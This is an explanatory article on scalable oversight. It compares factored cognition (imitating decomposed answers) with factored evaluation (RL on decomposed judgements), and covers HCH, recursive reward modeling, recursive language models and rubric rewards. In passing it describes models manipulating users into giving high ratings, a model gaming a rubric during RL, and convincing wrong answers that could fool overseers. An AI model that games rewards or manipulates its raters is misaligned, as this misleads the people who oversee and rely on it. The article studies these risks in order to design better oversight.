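# Factored Cognition and Factored Evaluation: Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Scalable Oversight

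## Supervising work that is too hard to check directly

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that a person cannot reliably do or check unaided. Two of its methods, factored cognition and factored evaluation, rely on small questions that people or models answer. Factored cognition divides the task itself into these questions. Someone combines the answers into a full one, and a model learns to imitate the result. In factored evaluation, a model completes the whole task first, and the questions are about the quality of its work. The answers determine a score, which the model is trained to increase.

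A 2019 experiment by Ought, a research nonprofit, shows the difficulty on a small scale. Participants judged claims about what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. Each judge could read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, which never covered the whole review. The judge therefore could not write a trustworthy answer or check someone else's against the full text. Two experts who had access to the full review each gave an answer. One was honest, and the other tried to pass off a plausible wrong answer as the right one. The judge had to choose between them using quotations and follow-up questions.

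The handicap was artificial, since anyone can read a record review in a few minutes. Ought imposed it to mimic knowledge gaps that can't be closed so quickly. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* starts with such a case, a person wondering whether to have laser eye surgery. Doctors and former patients know more about the operation than the person does, and machines may one day know more than either. But the outcome of a decision can take years to appear, and good and bad advice may look equally sensible to a layperson. If the experts care only about how their answers are scored, the person needs a scoring method that favours helpful answers.

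### Where a training signal comes from

The same problem arises whenever developers train a model, because they need a training signal, which is information about which outputs are better and which are worse. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this signal can come from. For some tasks, it can come from an algorithm, such as a short program that determines who won a game of Go. For others, it can come from people, who can label a photograph or judge whether a car drove well. A third group of tasks is "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can perform these tasks, or understand enough of the situation to judge how well a machine has performed them.

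One can wait for results, but results such as economic growth take years to observe. The common shortcut is a proxy, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what people want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A model under strong pressure to raise reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings, which would then no longer reflect that benefit.

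A task can also be too expensive to supervise directly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) wanted to train a model to summarise whole novels. Ordinarily, a person must read the novel before writing or grading such a summary. They estimated that collecting data this way would cost over 50 times more per example than their own method, which worked on pieces of the book.

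There are two main ways to train a model on a signal. In imitation learning, a demonstrator supplies an example of good output, and training makes that output more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own output, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable than low-scoring ones. If *p*(*X*) is the probability that the model gives answer *X* to a question, imitation takes the demonstrator's answer *X\** and moves the model's parameters along the gradient ∇ log *p*(*X\**), the direction that raises the probability of *X\** fastest. The simplest form of RL draws an answer *X* from the model and moves the parameters along *r*(*X*) · ∇ log *p*(*X*), where *r*(*X*) is the score. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) applies it to this setting.

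Suppose the task is to list the nouns in "The dog chased the cat", and the model answers "dog" seven times in ten and "dog, cat" the other three. If a demonstrator writes "dog, cat", imitation learning can train on that answer immediately, whatever the model tends to say. Under RL, with a score of 1 for the complete list and 0 for anything else, the model's parameters change only in the three cases in ten when it produces the complete list. If it never did, RL would have nothing to reinforce. However, RL does not need anyone to write the list. It needs a scorer who can recognise the list and respond sensibly to every other answer the model might produce.

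### Amplification and distillation

Neither form of training helps if nobody can supply the demonstration or the score. Amplification is a proposed way to build an overseer (the whole process, human or machine, that supplies the training signal) that can do more than the person at its centre. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines it as a human answering a question with access to a model. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the human thinks of a useful subquestion and a copy of the current model answers it. After several rounds, the human writes the final answer.

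In their example, the question is what the largest risks would be in carrying out the design described in a hundred-page document. The human doesn't have to read the whole document, because copies of the model can report on separate parts. The human decides which parts matter and how the reports fit together. If the human and the copies together do better than one copy alone, the model can learn from them.

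The group is slow, though, and it gets slower with depth. If each question needs two helpers, and each helper needs two more, the number of helpers doubles at every level. Distillation avoids this slowdown by training one fast model to replace the group. The human then uses the fast model as a helper in the next round of amplification to attempt harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The subquestions serve only to generate training data. The distilled model learns to produce answers from questions, and its method may be quite unlike the human's.

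"Distillation" here means training by either imitation or RL, as it does in writing on amplification. Paul Christiano, in a comment under William_S's post, said RL was the procedure he usually mentioned for this step. The word also has a narrower current meaning, as in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, which uses it for training one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one.

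### How "factored cognition" changed its meaning

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought to study how machine learning could help people think. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended an early grant of $525,000 and described the planned research as work on deliberation and amplification. By mid-2018 Ought's main project was called Factored Cognition. Ought (2018) set out to learn whether people could answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces, each for someone "who [doesn't] know the big picture". This restriction made the experiment a real test of decomposition, because no participant could solve the whole problem alone.

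In these early experiments, participants broke up the task. A participant might be asked "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and return a list. In March 2019 Ought switched to breaking up the evaluation, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A participant would then choose whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to the noun question. A model can be trained to copy the lists from the first kind of experiment, or rewarded for giving the answers that participants choose in the second.

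On 1 August 2019 Ought published the transcript of the talk about eye surgery, which named the new scheme "factored evaluation" and described it to machine-learning researchers as effectively amplification with RL as the distillation step. The same month, issue 62 of Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter paired factored cognition with imitation learning in the distillation step, and factored evaluation with RL. Stuhlmüller described the switch in the same terms in a forum comment.

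By its October 2019 progress update, Ought was calling the older approach "factored generation" and treating both it and factored evaluation as kinds of factored cognition. Ought also acknowledged in the update that it had not yet shown factored evaluation to work reliably on its reading questions. It kept the broad sense of factored cognition in its later primer for programmers, where the chapter *Factored Cognition* applies the term to any splitting of learning and reasoning into small, mostly independent tasks. Others kept the narrower sense. CeSIA's *Factored Cognition*, part of a textbook on AI safety, still explains the idea as recording how people solve problems in small explicit steps and training models to imitate them.

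Factored cognition became associated with imitation partly because of how people first explained it. Looking back on his 2018 presentation of the project, Stuhlmüller wrote that he would now describe distillation as using RL because, although imitation is easier to explain, a competitive system would probably need RL. He also wanted to reserve "factored cognition" for the research question of whether and how complex thinking can be split into small, meaningful pieces. Answering that question would not by itself provide a training method.

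From here on, "factored cognition" is used in the narrow sense of breaking a task into subtasks and combining their answers, as distinct from factored evaluation. This sense is more useful for comparing the two methods.

### Two separate choices

Shah pairs what to break up with how the model learns from the result, but a designer can choose each independently.

| | Training by imitation | Training by RL |
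|---|---|---|
| **Breaking up the task** | Factored cognition: the overseer assembles an answer from subanswers, and the model learns to reproduce it | Book summaries: the model writes summaries of passages, then summaries of those summaries, and earns a reward for each |
| **Breaking up the evaluation** | Search and copy: the overseer scores many candidate answers, and the model learns to reproduce the best | Factored evaluation: the overseer scores the model's answers by way of small questions, and the model learns to score higher |

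Factored cognition is usually paired with imitation because breaking up a task produces an answer the model can copy, while factored evaluation is usually paired with reinforcement learning because breaking up an evaluation produces a verdict the model can be trained to maximise. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments. They trained a small model by supervised learning on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. But they expected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the amplified overseer and train the model to maximise it.

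*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) develops that second path as recursive reward modeling. Reward modeling means training a model to predict people's judgements and then using its predictions as the reward. In the recursive version, assistants help people judge. A person training a model to write fantasy novels, for instance, could rely on assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, instead of reading each novel in full before judging it. The paper presents the scheme as a form of amplification in which reward modeling replaces imitation.

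Wu and colleagues applied RL to a task broken into parts, summarising books. A fixed rule cut each book into passages. People wrote summaries of some passages, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, learned to imitate them. Next, people compared pairs of the model's own summaries, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and RL trained the summariser to score well on that reward model. The team then joined the short summaries and repeated the procedure on the resulting text, level by level, until one summary covered the book. Each summary was rewarded separately, and no reward passed between levels. The distinction between the table's rows is slightly less clear here, because the lower-level summaries help the model to write and also help the person to judge, who reads them instead of the book when comparing two higher-level summaries.

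The remaining cell is more contentious. William_S describes an update in which the computer samples many candidate answers, has the amplified overseer rate each one, and keeps the highest-rated. Training then makes that answer more probable, as if a demonstrator had written it. In a comment on the post, Shah objected that this is actually RL, because replacing the overseer's rating with an ordinary reward function gives a recognisable RL algorithm that searches at random and reinforces what it finds. In his view, true imitation would ask the amplified overseer for its own answer and copy it.

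Shah is right about the algorithm as written, since what the model copies depends only on the overseer's ratings. William_S replied that he meant imitating a human who may do anything, including searching every possible answer for the one with the highest rating. The human can run such a search by default, and forbidding it might make the system less capable. So a method can count as imitation and still involve a search for high ratings, because the search can be part of the behaviour the model imitates rather than part of the training algorithm.

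For the album review, training by imitation needs an overseer that can work out the reviewer's opinion from 650-character fragments, and a model that can reproduce the overseer's conclusion. Training by RL needs an overseer that ranks the right answer above everything else the model may produce, though the overseer does not have to compose the answer itself. If the judging process ranks a wrong answer higher and the model ever produces it, RL will make that answer more common. The choice between the two methods depends mainly on whether people and models can meet either set of requirements, and how much effort that would take.

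## Decomposing the task and imitating the result

Before a model can learn by imitation, someone has to produce the answers it will copy. In factored cognition, a person produces them by asking smaller questions, which copies of the model answer. *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) gives an example in which the person must find out whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and the model can't answer directly. The person first asks how to quantify solubility, and the model answers that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much of each dissolves in a litre, and the model answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. From this, the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble.

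The model could supply both figures but had not put them together. The original question and the person's conclusion now make one training example.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure with two models. Call the person *H*, the model in training *M*, and the person working with copies of that model Amp(*M*), short for amplification. A second model, *H′*, learns to do the person's part, so that the person doesn't have to work through every training question. Four processes run at the same time:

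1. The system draws a question *Q* from a training distribution. *H* asks a subquestion *Q*₁ and *M* gives an answer *A*₁. This happens a fixed number of times, *k*, and then *H* writes a final answer *A*. The system stores the whole transcript (*Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Q*ₖ, *A*ₖ, *A*).
2. *H′* trains on the transcripts to predict each of the person's decisions, meaning the subquestions and the final answer.
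3. *H′* takes the person's place on new questions. It asks the subquestions, copies of *M* answer them, and *H′* writes the final answer. This time the system stores only *Q* and *A*.
4. *M* trains on these pairs, so that it learns to go from *Q* to *A* in one step.

The imitation loss that *M* minimises in the fourth process is

*L*(*θ*) = −E[log *p*_θ(*A* | *Q*)]

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and E is an average over the training questions and the answers that the amplified system gives to them. If *M* gives the system's answer to a question half the time, its loss on that question is 0.69. If it gives that answer nine times in ten, the loss drops to 0.11. The loss for *H′* has the same form, with one term for each decision in a transcript:

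*L*(*φ*) = −Σᵢ log *p*_φ(*Q*ᵢ | *Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Q*ᵢ₋₁, *A*ᵢ₋₁) − log *p*_φ(*A* | *Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Q*ₖ, *A*ₖ)

Neither formula has a term for whether *A* is true. The only standard is the answer the person reaches by splitting the question and combining the answers to its parts, so *M* can learn the person's mistakes too.

At the start, *M* answers at random, so its subanswers are useless. The person can still answer some easy questions alone, and *M* learns to copy those answers. Once *M* can answer easy questions, the person can use its subanswers to answer slightly harder ones, which *M* then learns to answer too. *H′* has to train throughout, because the person responds differently as the subanswers improve.

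OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short account for general readers, sets out two assumptions behind the method, that people can identify the smaller parts of a task and that they can do very small instances of it themselves. Someone defending a computer network, for example, could split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. A very small instance of the task would be deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious.

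### Humans consulting HCH

If every round of training worked perfectly, the first model would answer as the person does alone. The second would answer as the person does with the first model's help, and each later model would stand in for a tree of people one level deeper. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes where this leads. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In the notation above, HCH is a model for which *M* = Amp(*M*), so another round of amplification changes nothing.

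Running such a tree with real people would be very expensive. If each person asks five subquestions and there are six levels below the root, the tree has

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531

nodes. At fifteen minutes per node, that is nearly 4,900 hours of work on one question. Automating nine-tenths of the nodes would still leave about 1,950 for people to do.

Distillation avoids most of this work by replacing whole subtrees with single model calls. Each of the root's five subquestions heads a subtree of 3,906 nodes, which one call to a well-trained model can replace, so the person at the root needs only five calls. One more round of training yields a model that answers the root question in a single call. Each round needs many example questions, but each example takes only one person (or *H′*) and five calls, however deep the tree is. Adding a level to the tree therefore adds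 one round of training instead of multiplying the work by about five.

This arithmetic assumes exact imitation. According to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, training reaches HCH only in the limit of infinite data, model size and training time. paulfchristiano therefore defines a version of HCH for a real prediction algorithm, in which the algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting the algorithm's own predictions. He also defines an RL version, in which the algorithm maximises the person's evaluation. Neither version can be more capable than its underlying algorithm. His intuition was that the RL version could probably match that algorithm's abilities, but the prediction version probably couldn't.

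HCH has problems even as an ideal. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, the copies form an endless chain and none of them does any work. A commenter under the post suggested that Hugh should answer whatever he can and split the rest into simpler questions, so that the chain ends. Another commenter pointed out that many machines might satisfy the definition. One of them could return a "universal answer" that persuades any Hugh who reads it to return the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH isn't unique if the chain of questions need not end, and said that someone would have to rule out bad solutions.

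### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on their five toy problems, which all have exact answers. A hand-written algorithm that could split each problem stood in for the person. The last column shows how often they had to call the algorithm.

| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle? | Do half the repetitions, then the other half | 7,000 |
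| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable whose definition may depend on other variables? | Find the values of those variables, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is one point from another in a network of one-way links? | Find the first point on the way, then ask how far it is from there | 24,000 |
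| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains this one? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask about that point | 20,000 |

The algorithm could also query individual facts, such as whether a link joins two particular points, and it always received the correct answer. Neither the algorithm nor *H′* had access to a whole network or function, as *M* did, so the amplified system got its information about each one through these facts. Problem size started at 8 and rose one step at a time to 64, increasing whenever *M* matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

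The team also trained the same kind of model on the true answers. Compared with that model, amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown. It used somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, because each training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both *M* and *H′*. The team had not expected amplification to outperform training on the true answers, since amplification had less information to learn from.

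The expert had to handle only the 6,000 to 24,000 calls per task in the table, whereas learning from true answers took tens of millions of examples. *M* still needed many training answers, but *H′* and the copies of *M* generated them. The method would be very useful when a person can split a question but can't answer it. Christiano and colleagues expected to need many more decompositions on realistic tasks, where predicting the person might require a high-quality language model.

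They also measured how accuracy changed with depth on the permutation task. *M* was always less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at a given depth than *M* was one level shallower, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. These losses were small enough for training to succeed, but the tasks were unusually clean. Each had a known decomposition, which the algorithm applied without error. The experiments show that the loop can be stable without any outside measure of success. They did not test whether people can decompose realistic problems, or whether a model could learn the messier decompositions people would use.

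In 2019, Ought made an early attempt with language by fine-tuning GPT-2, then a recent OpenAI language model, to split questions from a dataset called Complex Web Questions. One of these asks what role the actress who played Martha Alston had in *Finding Nemo*. The system wrote subquestions, sent them to Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

Ought also collected estimation problems, such as the number of cells in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog. The human solution divides the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. GPT-2 could learn such steps only after Ought put the data into a rigid format, and its predictions matched the human steps 15% of the time. That figure may understate its ability, since steps that differ from the human ones can also be sound. Ought called both results weak initial evidence that this kind of fine-tuning might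 be promising. They are now mainly of historical interest, because current models can break down a task without any training on decompositions.

### Language models that call themselves

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system that lets an ordinary language model decompose tasks involving very long texts. The text is stored in a programming environment, outside the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once). The main model initially receives only a description of the text, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code that cuts the text into pieces, calls a model on each piece and combines the results. At a recursion depth of 1, these calls go to an ordinary model, while at greater depths the called models can make further calls in the same way.

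Two of the tests required information from almost the whole text. Answers in OOLONG depend on nearly every entry in a list, and answers in OOLONG-Pairs depend on nearly every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering its calls, and for Qwen3-Coder, an open model.

| | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, Pairs | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, Pairs |
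|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Programming environment, no calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

More than half of GPT-5's gain on pairs came from the programming environment, before it made any calls. Calls added another 32 points by depth 3. Qwen3-Coder did best on both tests at depth 1. Zhang and colleagues attribute its decline at greater depths to syntax errors in its code, which multiply when each call has to write its own code. The tests had only 50 and 20 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

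Recursion helped much less when the answer depended on only a few passages. On a test with 1,000 documents, far too much text for GPT-5 to read at once, the system scored 88.0 without recursive calls and 91.3 with them.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 records of the much larger Qwen3-Coder working recursively. Although the training tasks were unrelated to the four tests, the small model's scores as a recursive system rose by a median of 28.3%, and it ran more than three times as fast. This resembles training *H′* in the 2018 loop, with a stronger model in the person's place. The small model learned to manage the recursive calls, but it still has to make them every time it answers a question. The experiment did not include training a model to give the final answers without those calls.

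Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, also trained models on decompositions, but took the decompositions from exact procedures. They fine-tuned a language model on a search method for logic puzzles, in which each call explores one possible assignment of values. They also trained a small model from scratch to evaluate positions in 4×4 Go, using records from a program that solves the game exactly. Both models became more accurate on long problems while reading only a little text at each step.

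*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit from hiding most of the work from each copy. It compares two models trained on the same recursive calculations. One read everything written so far, as in ordinary step-by-step reasoning, while the other, the recursive model, read only the subproblem in front of it. On new problems like those in training, the recursive model needed fewer training examples, but the model that read everything caught up with enough data. On calculations only modestly longer than those in training, the recursive model stayed accurate, while the other model's accuracy collapsed.

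Their explanation is that a model with access to the full record can learn a shortcut. If the result of some inner step happens to equal the final answer throughout training, the model can learn to copy that result, but this fails when the surrounding text changes. A model that never sees the surrounding text can't learn the shortcut. The benefit depends on each subproblem's description containing all the information needed to solve it.

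### Whether hard problems split

Many problems may not meet that condition. An engineer struggling with a laser may find that the best fix is a different algorithm, or that the customer never needed the feature that caused the trouble. To see this, one person has to understand the laser, the software and the customer. This is why ten people designing a device together spend much of their time explaining things to each other. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each might spend all of it catching up. Because the method splits each part again, a single part that resists splitting can also spoil the whole answer.

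paulfchristiano had already raised an extreme case. Suppose a group has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, each member works for one day, and none has ever met calculus. Probably no member can come to understand the theory in a day. The understanding would have to be spread across the group, and yet members would have to write individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. He called this a hard problem. In the comments on HCH, he nevertheless guessed that ten levels of people, each with a day to think and ten questions to ask, could get from no calculus to roughly general relativity, provided they could pass around references to large documents. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work. He added that most people were less optimistic, and the commenter who had asked replied that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

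Ought tried something similar on a small scale. Participants took turns of a few minutes each on a programming puzzle and left notes in a shared document for the next person. By one participant's account, people used up their turns reading the notes and repeating earlier work, until someone ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle alone. This is weak evidence against decomposition in general, because the time limit was severe and the participants had little chance to develop a way of working together. One defender of decomposition had predicted the failure for this reason and said he would have expected more from half-hour turns. Ought also reported that factored cognition needed extremely large trees for tasks of any interesting complexity, which was one reason it turned to factored evaluation.

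Defenders of the method reply that it requires less than critics suppose. According to Christiano and colleagues, ten copies that together do 10% better than one copy provide a useful training signal, however inefficient the collaboration. The copies can work one after another and, unlike employees, have no careers or departments to protect. The trained model also does not have to divide the problem the way the person does. Designers can put a lot of effort into one good procedure for working together and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach its procedures to each employee.

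Critics answer that small companies have trouble coordinating even when everyone wants the same thing. People who share a goal still have to find out what their colleagues know, and this tends to get harder as the organisation grows. This seems a fair answer to the point about careers and departments, but it doesn't refute the 10% argument, which allows for a lot of waste. That argument does need some improvement in every round, though, and the improvement may stop if the problem requires an insight that no way of dividing it will produce. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes the same risk, that trees of people might be unable to replace intuitive flashes of insight.

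In a mathematical sense, every computable problem can be divided into parts. Yang and colleagues proved that if a recursive model can read *S* tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, where *S* is at least the length of the problem, it can carry out any computation of up to about 2 to the power of *cS* steps, where *c* is a constant. A model that keeps all its work in one text would need a text of about that length. But the number of nested calls may also grow exponentially, and the model may repeat the same calls many times. The proof also starts from a computation that already solves the problem and shows how to divide it into calls. Someone designing a transit system has no such computation to start from, and finding a good way to divide the work may be most of the difficulty.

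A result from Zhang and colleagues separates these two difficulties. They gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems made of interdependent parts. It solved 38.7% on its own and 50.6% with recursive calls, but the effect varied widely by subject. Recursive calls raised the chess score from 36.6% to 93.0%, but lowered the mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6% and the computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the researchers added hints about how to break the problems up, the scores rose to 32.0% in mathematics, 46.0% in computer science, and 65.6% overall. On these problems, the model could often solve the parts but needed a person to tell it how to find them.

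## Decomposing the evaluation and training on the verdict

Factored evaluation doesn't require anyone to find a way of dividing the task itself, because the overseer divides up only the work of judging the answer. Suppose the question is how to travel by train from Edinburgh to Lyon in one day for under £250. Training on this question takes five steps:

1. The model receives the question *Y* and produces an answer *X*, here an itinerary with times and fares.
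2. The overseer receives a question about the answer: "How good is answer *X* to question *Y*?" It splits this into smaller questions, such as whether each train runs that day, whether the traveller has time to change, and whether the fares add up to less than £250.
3. Judges, who may be people or models, settle these questions separately. A judge who looks up one train in a timetable doesn't need to see the rest of the itinerary. If a question is still too hard, the judge can split it again.
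4. The overseer combines the verdicts into a score. An itinerary that passes three checks out of four might score 0.75.
5. RL makes the answer more or less probable, depending on its score.

Ought's judges chose between two answers instead of scoring one. Whenever a judge asked the two experts a question, another judge chose between their replies in the same way. The process stopped when a judge could choose without asking anything.

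### How a score changes the model

Let *r*(*X*) be the amplified overseer's reply when someone asks how good answer *X* is to question *Y*. Training aims to raise the model's average score,

*J*(*θ*) = Σ *p*_θ(*X*) *r*(*X*)

where *p*_θ(*X*) is the probability that the model gives answer *X*, and the sum runs over every possible answer. No overseer could score them all. REINFORCE, the standard RL algorithm that William_S applied to this setting, works from samples instead. Because ∇*p* = *p* ∇ log *p*, the gradient of the average score is itself an average over answers that the model gives:

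∇*J*(*θ*) = Σ *r*(*X*) ∇*p*_θ(*X*) = E[*r*(*X*) ∇ log *p*_θ(*X*)]

Averaged over many sampled answers, steps along *r*(*X*) ∇ log *p*_θ(*X*) therefore follow the direction that raises the average score fastest. The overseer has to return a number but doesn't have to show how the answer should change.

In the earlier noun example, the model answers "dog" seven times in ten and "dog, cat" the other three. Suppose the overseer gives the incomplete list 0.5 and the complete list 1. Both scores are positive, so each update makes the sampled answer more probable, even when it is the worse one. The complete list becomes more probable only on average. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, often the average score, which here is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65. The incomplete list then scores −0.15 and the complete one +0.35, so training makes the first less probable and the second more probable.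 Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged but makes individual updates vary less.

Under William_S's post, Rohin Shah asked why this needs RL at all. RL usually deals with tasks such as games, in which a reward depends on a long series of moves and the algorithm has to work out which moves deserve the credit. Here the overseer scores the answer once and no later rewards follow. Christiano replied that the model still has to produce its answer one word at a time. If the words are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, then

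log *p*(*X*) = Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *Y*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Shah restated the problem as a game. The position is the question and the answer so far, and each move adds a word. Only the last move receives a reward, which is the overseer's score. Training on a high-scoring answer makes every word in it more probable, including any that made the answer worse. Good words become more probable than bad ones only over many samples, because they appear more often in high-scoring answers.

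Christiano's version also needed a value function, a learned estimate of the final score that serves as the baseline. A common substitute is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. Even if the judges settled ten questions about ten different sentences, the model is trained on a single score that combines their verdicts.

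### Training the helpers

Models that help the judges also need training. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes training them in order of task difficulty. The user first trains an agent, *A*₁, on work the user can judge unaided. At each later step *k*, agent *A*ₖ₋₁ helps the user judge the work of *A*ₖ. These assisted judgements train the reward model for *A*ₖ.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper. A second agent helps the user review the result by checking that the experiments were sound and the text reports them accurately. Reviewing also takes expertise, but usually less than doing the research. With each added level, the user does a smaller share of the judging and relies more on agents from earlier steps.

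This works only if each helper's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. The list of things to check must also be complete, because *A*ₖ may do anything on a point no one checks. The paper suggests that one agent could propose the list while another looks for omissions. It leaves open whether a helper's small mistakes lead to larger ones in the next agent. If they don't, one could argue by induction that every agent in the series is trustworthy, because the first one is and each trustworthy agent allows the user to train another.

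Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* compares this scheme with a simpler one, approval-based amplification, in which *M* learns to maximise the approval of Amp(*M*), the person working with copies of *M*. The person approves or disapproves of one answer at a time, so *M* gains nothing by giving a poor answer now to earn a better score later. Recursive reward modeling also allows rewards that depend on a long series of actions. An agent can then learn long-term strategies, but overseers may find it harder to verify that it considers only the current step.

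The two schemes also differ from imitation in what perfect training would produce. Perfect imitation leads to HCH, a tree made up only of people. Perfect approval training leads to a model that gives the answer a person would approve of most after consulting a second model, which gives the answer a person would approve of most after consulting a third, and so on. These models may offer good ideas that no person would have had, but also bad ideas that sound convincing. According to the overview, good behaviour is much harder to guarantee from this tree than from HCH. One variant does lead to HCH, because the person decides what they would have answered before seeing the model's answer, then bases their approval on how close the two are.

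### Rewards built from rubrics

Language models now do much of the judging in RL, often using a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) used rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and, in a separate run, about 20,000 scientific ones. For each question, a stronger model wrote a rubric from a reference answer. Qwen then wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric, and GRPO used the scores to update Qwen.

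In the version closest to factored evaluation, the judge settles each item separately. If *c*ⱼ is 1 when the answer meets item *j* and 0 when it doesn't, and *w*ⱼ is the item's weight, the reward is

*r* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σⱼ *w*ⱼ

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction can cause harm. Four of the rubric's seven items cover the formula (weight 1.0), the safe dose (1.0), the reason for giving only part of the total (0.7) and a remark about the severity of the condition (0.3). On these four items, an answer that satisfies all but the last scores 2.7/3.0, or 0.9. An answer that applies the formula correctly but recommends the full 780 could harm the patient, yet the weighted sum still gives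 it 0.33 for the formula.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall from a less factored version, in which the judge saw the whole rubric but gave a single rating from 1 to 10. They suggest that fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune. On HealthBench, a test of clinical conversations, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on ratings given without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the test answers, which may have inflated the result. On a multiple-choice science test with an answer key, the gain was 7%.

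Other work gives reasons for asking the questions separately. *QED* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write proofs for open problems in mathematics. When one agent had to check the problem statement, the citations, the structure and every step, it tended to miss critical issues. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) sends a judge one criterion at a time, and the judge answers yes, part or no. Splitting the evaluation may help more with a long proof, where one bad step is easy to overlook, than with a medical answer that a judge can take in at once.

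The instructions for writing those criteria also warn against criteria that every answer will soon meet. Once every answer meets a criterion, it adds the same amount to every score and cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that have stopped distinguishing between answers, and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the model that answers.

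In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) introduce the criteria gradually. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the same model as judge. The judge compares stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, they add a new criterion and give it half the total weight, while the older ones share the rest. With a fixed rubric, progress stopped within a few hundred steps, partly because the model learned to game the rubric. With the gradual one, the model kept improving past 1,000 steps, and professional annotators preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

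The method also worked on health questions, using 13 general criteria instead of a separate rubric for each question. It raised the HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for training on question-specific rubrics. But comparing answers in pairs takes a lot of computation, since eight answers make 28 pairs, and judging each pair on 13 criteria requires 364 comparisons per question.

### Trained proof checkers

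Rubrics can also be useful where answer keys exist. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining answer keys for closed problems with rubrics for open ones outperformed using either alone. In mathematics, an answer key shows only whether the final answer is right. The reasoning may still be wrong, and a problem that asks for a proof may have no final answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to check proofs and used its verdicts as the reward in training a model to write them.

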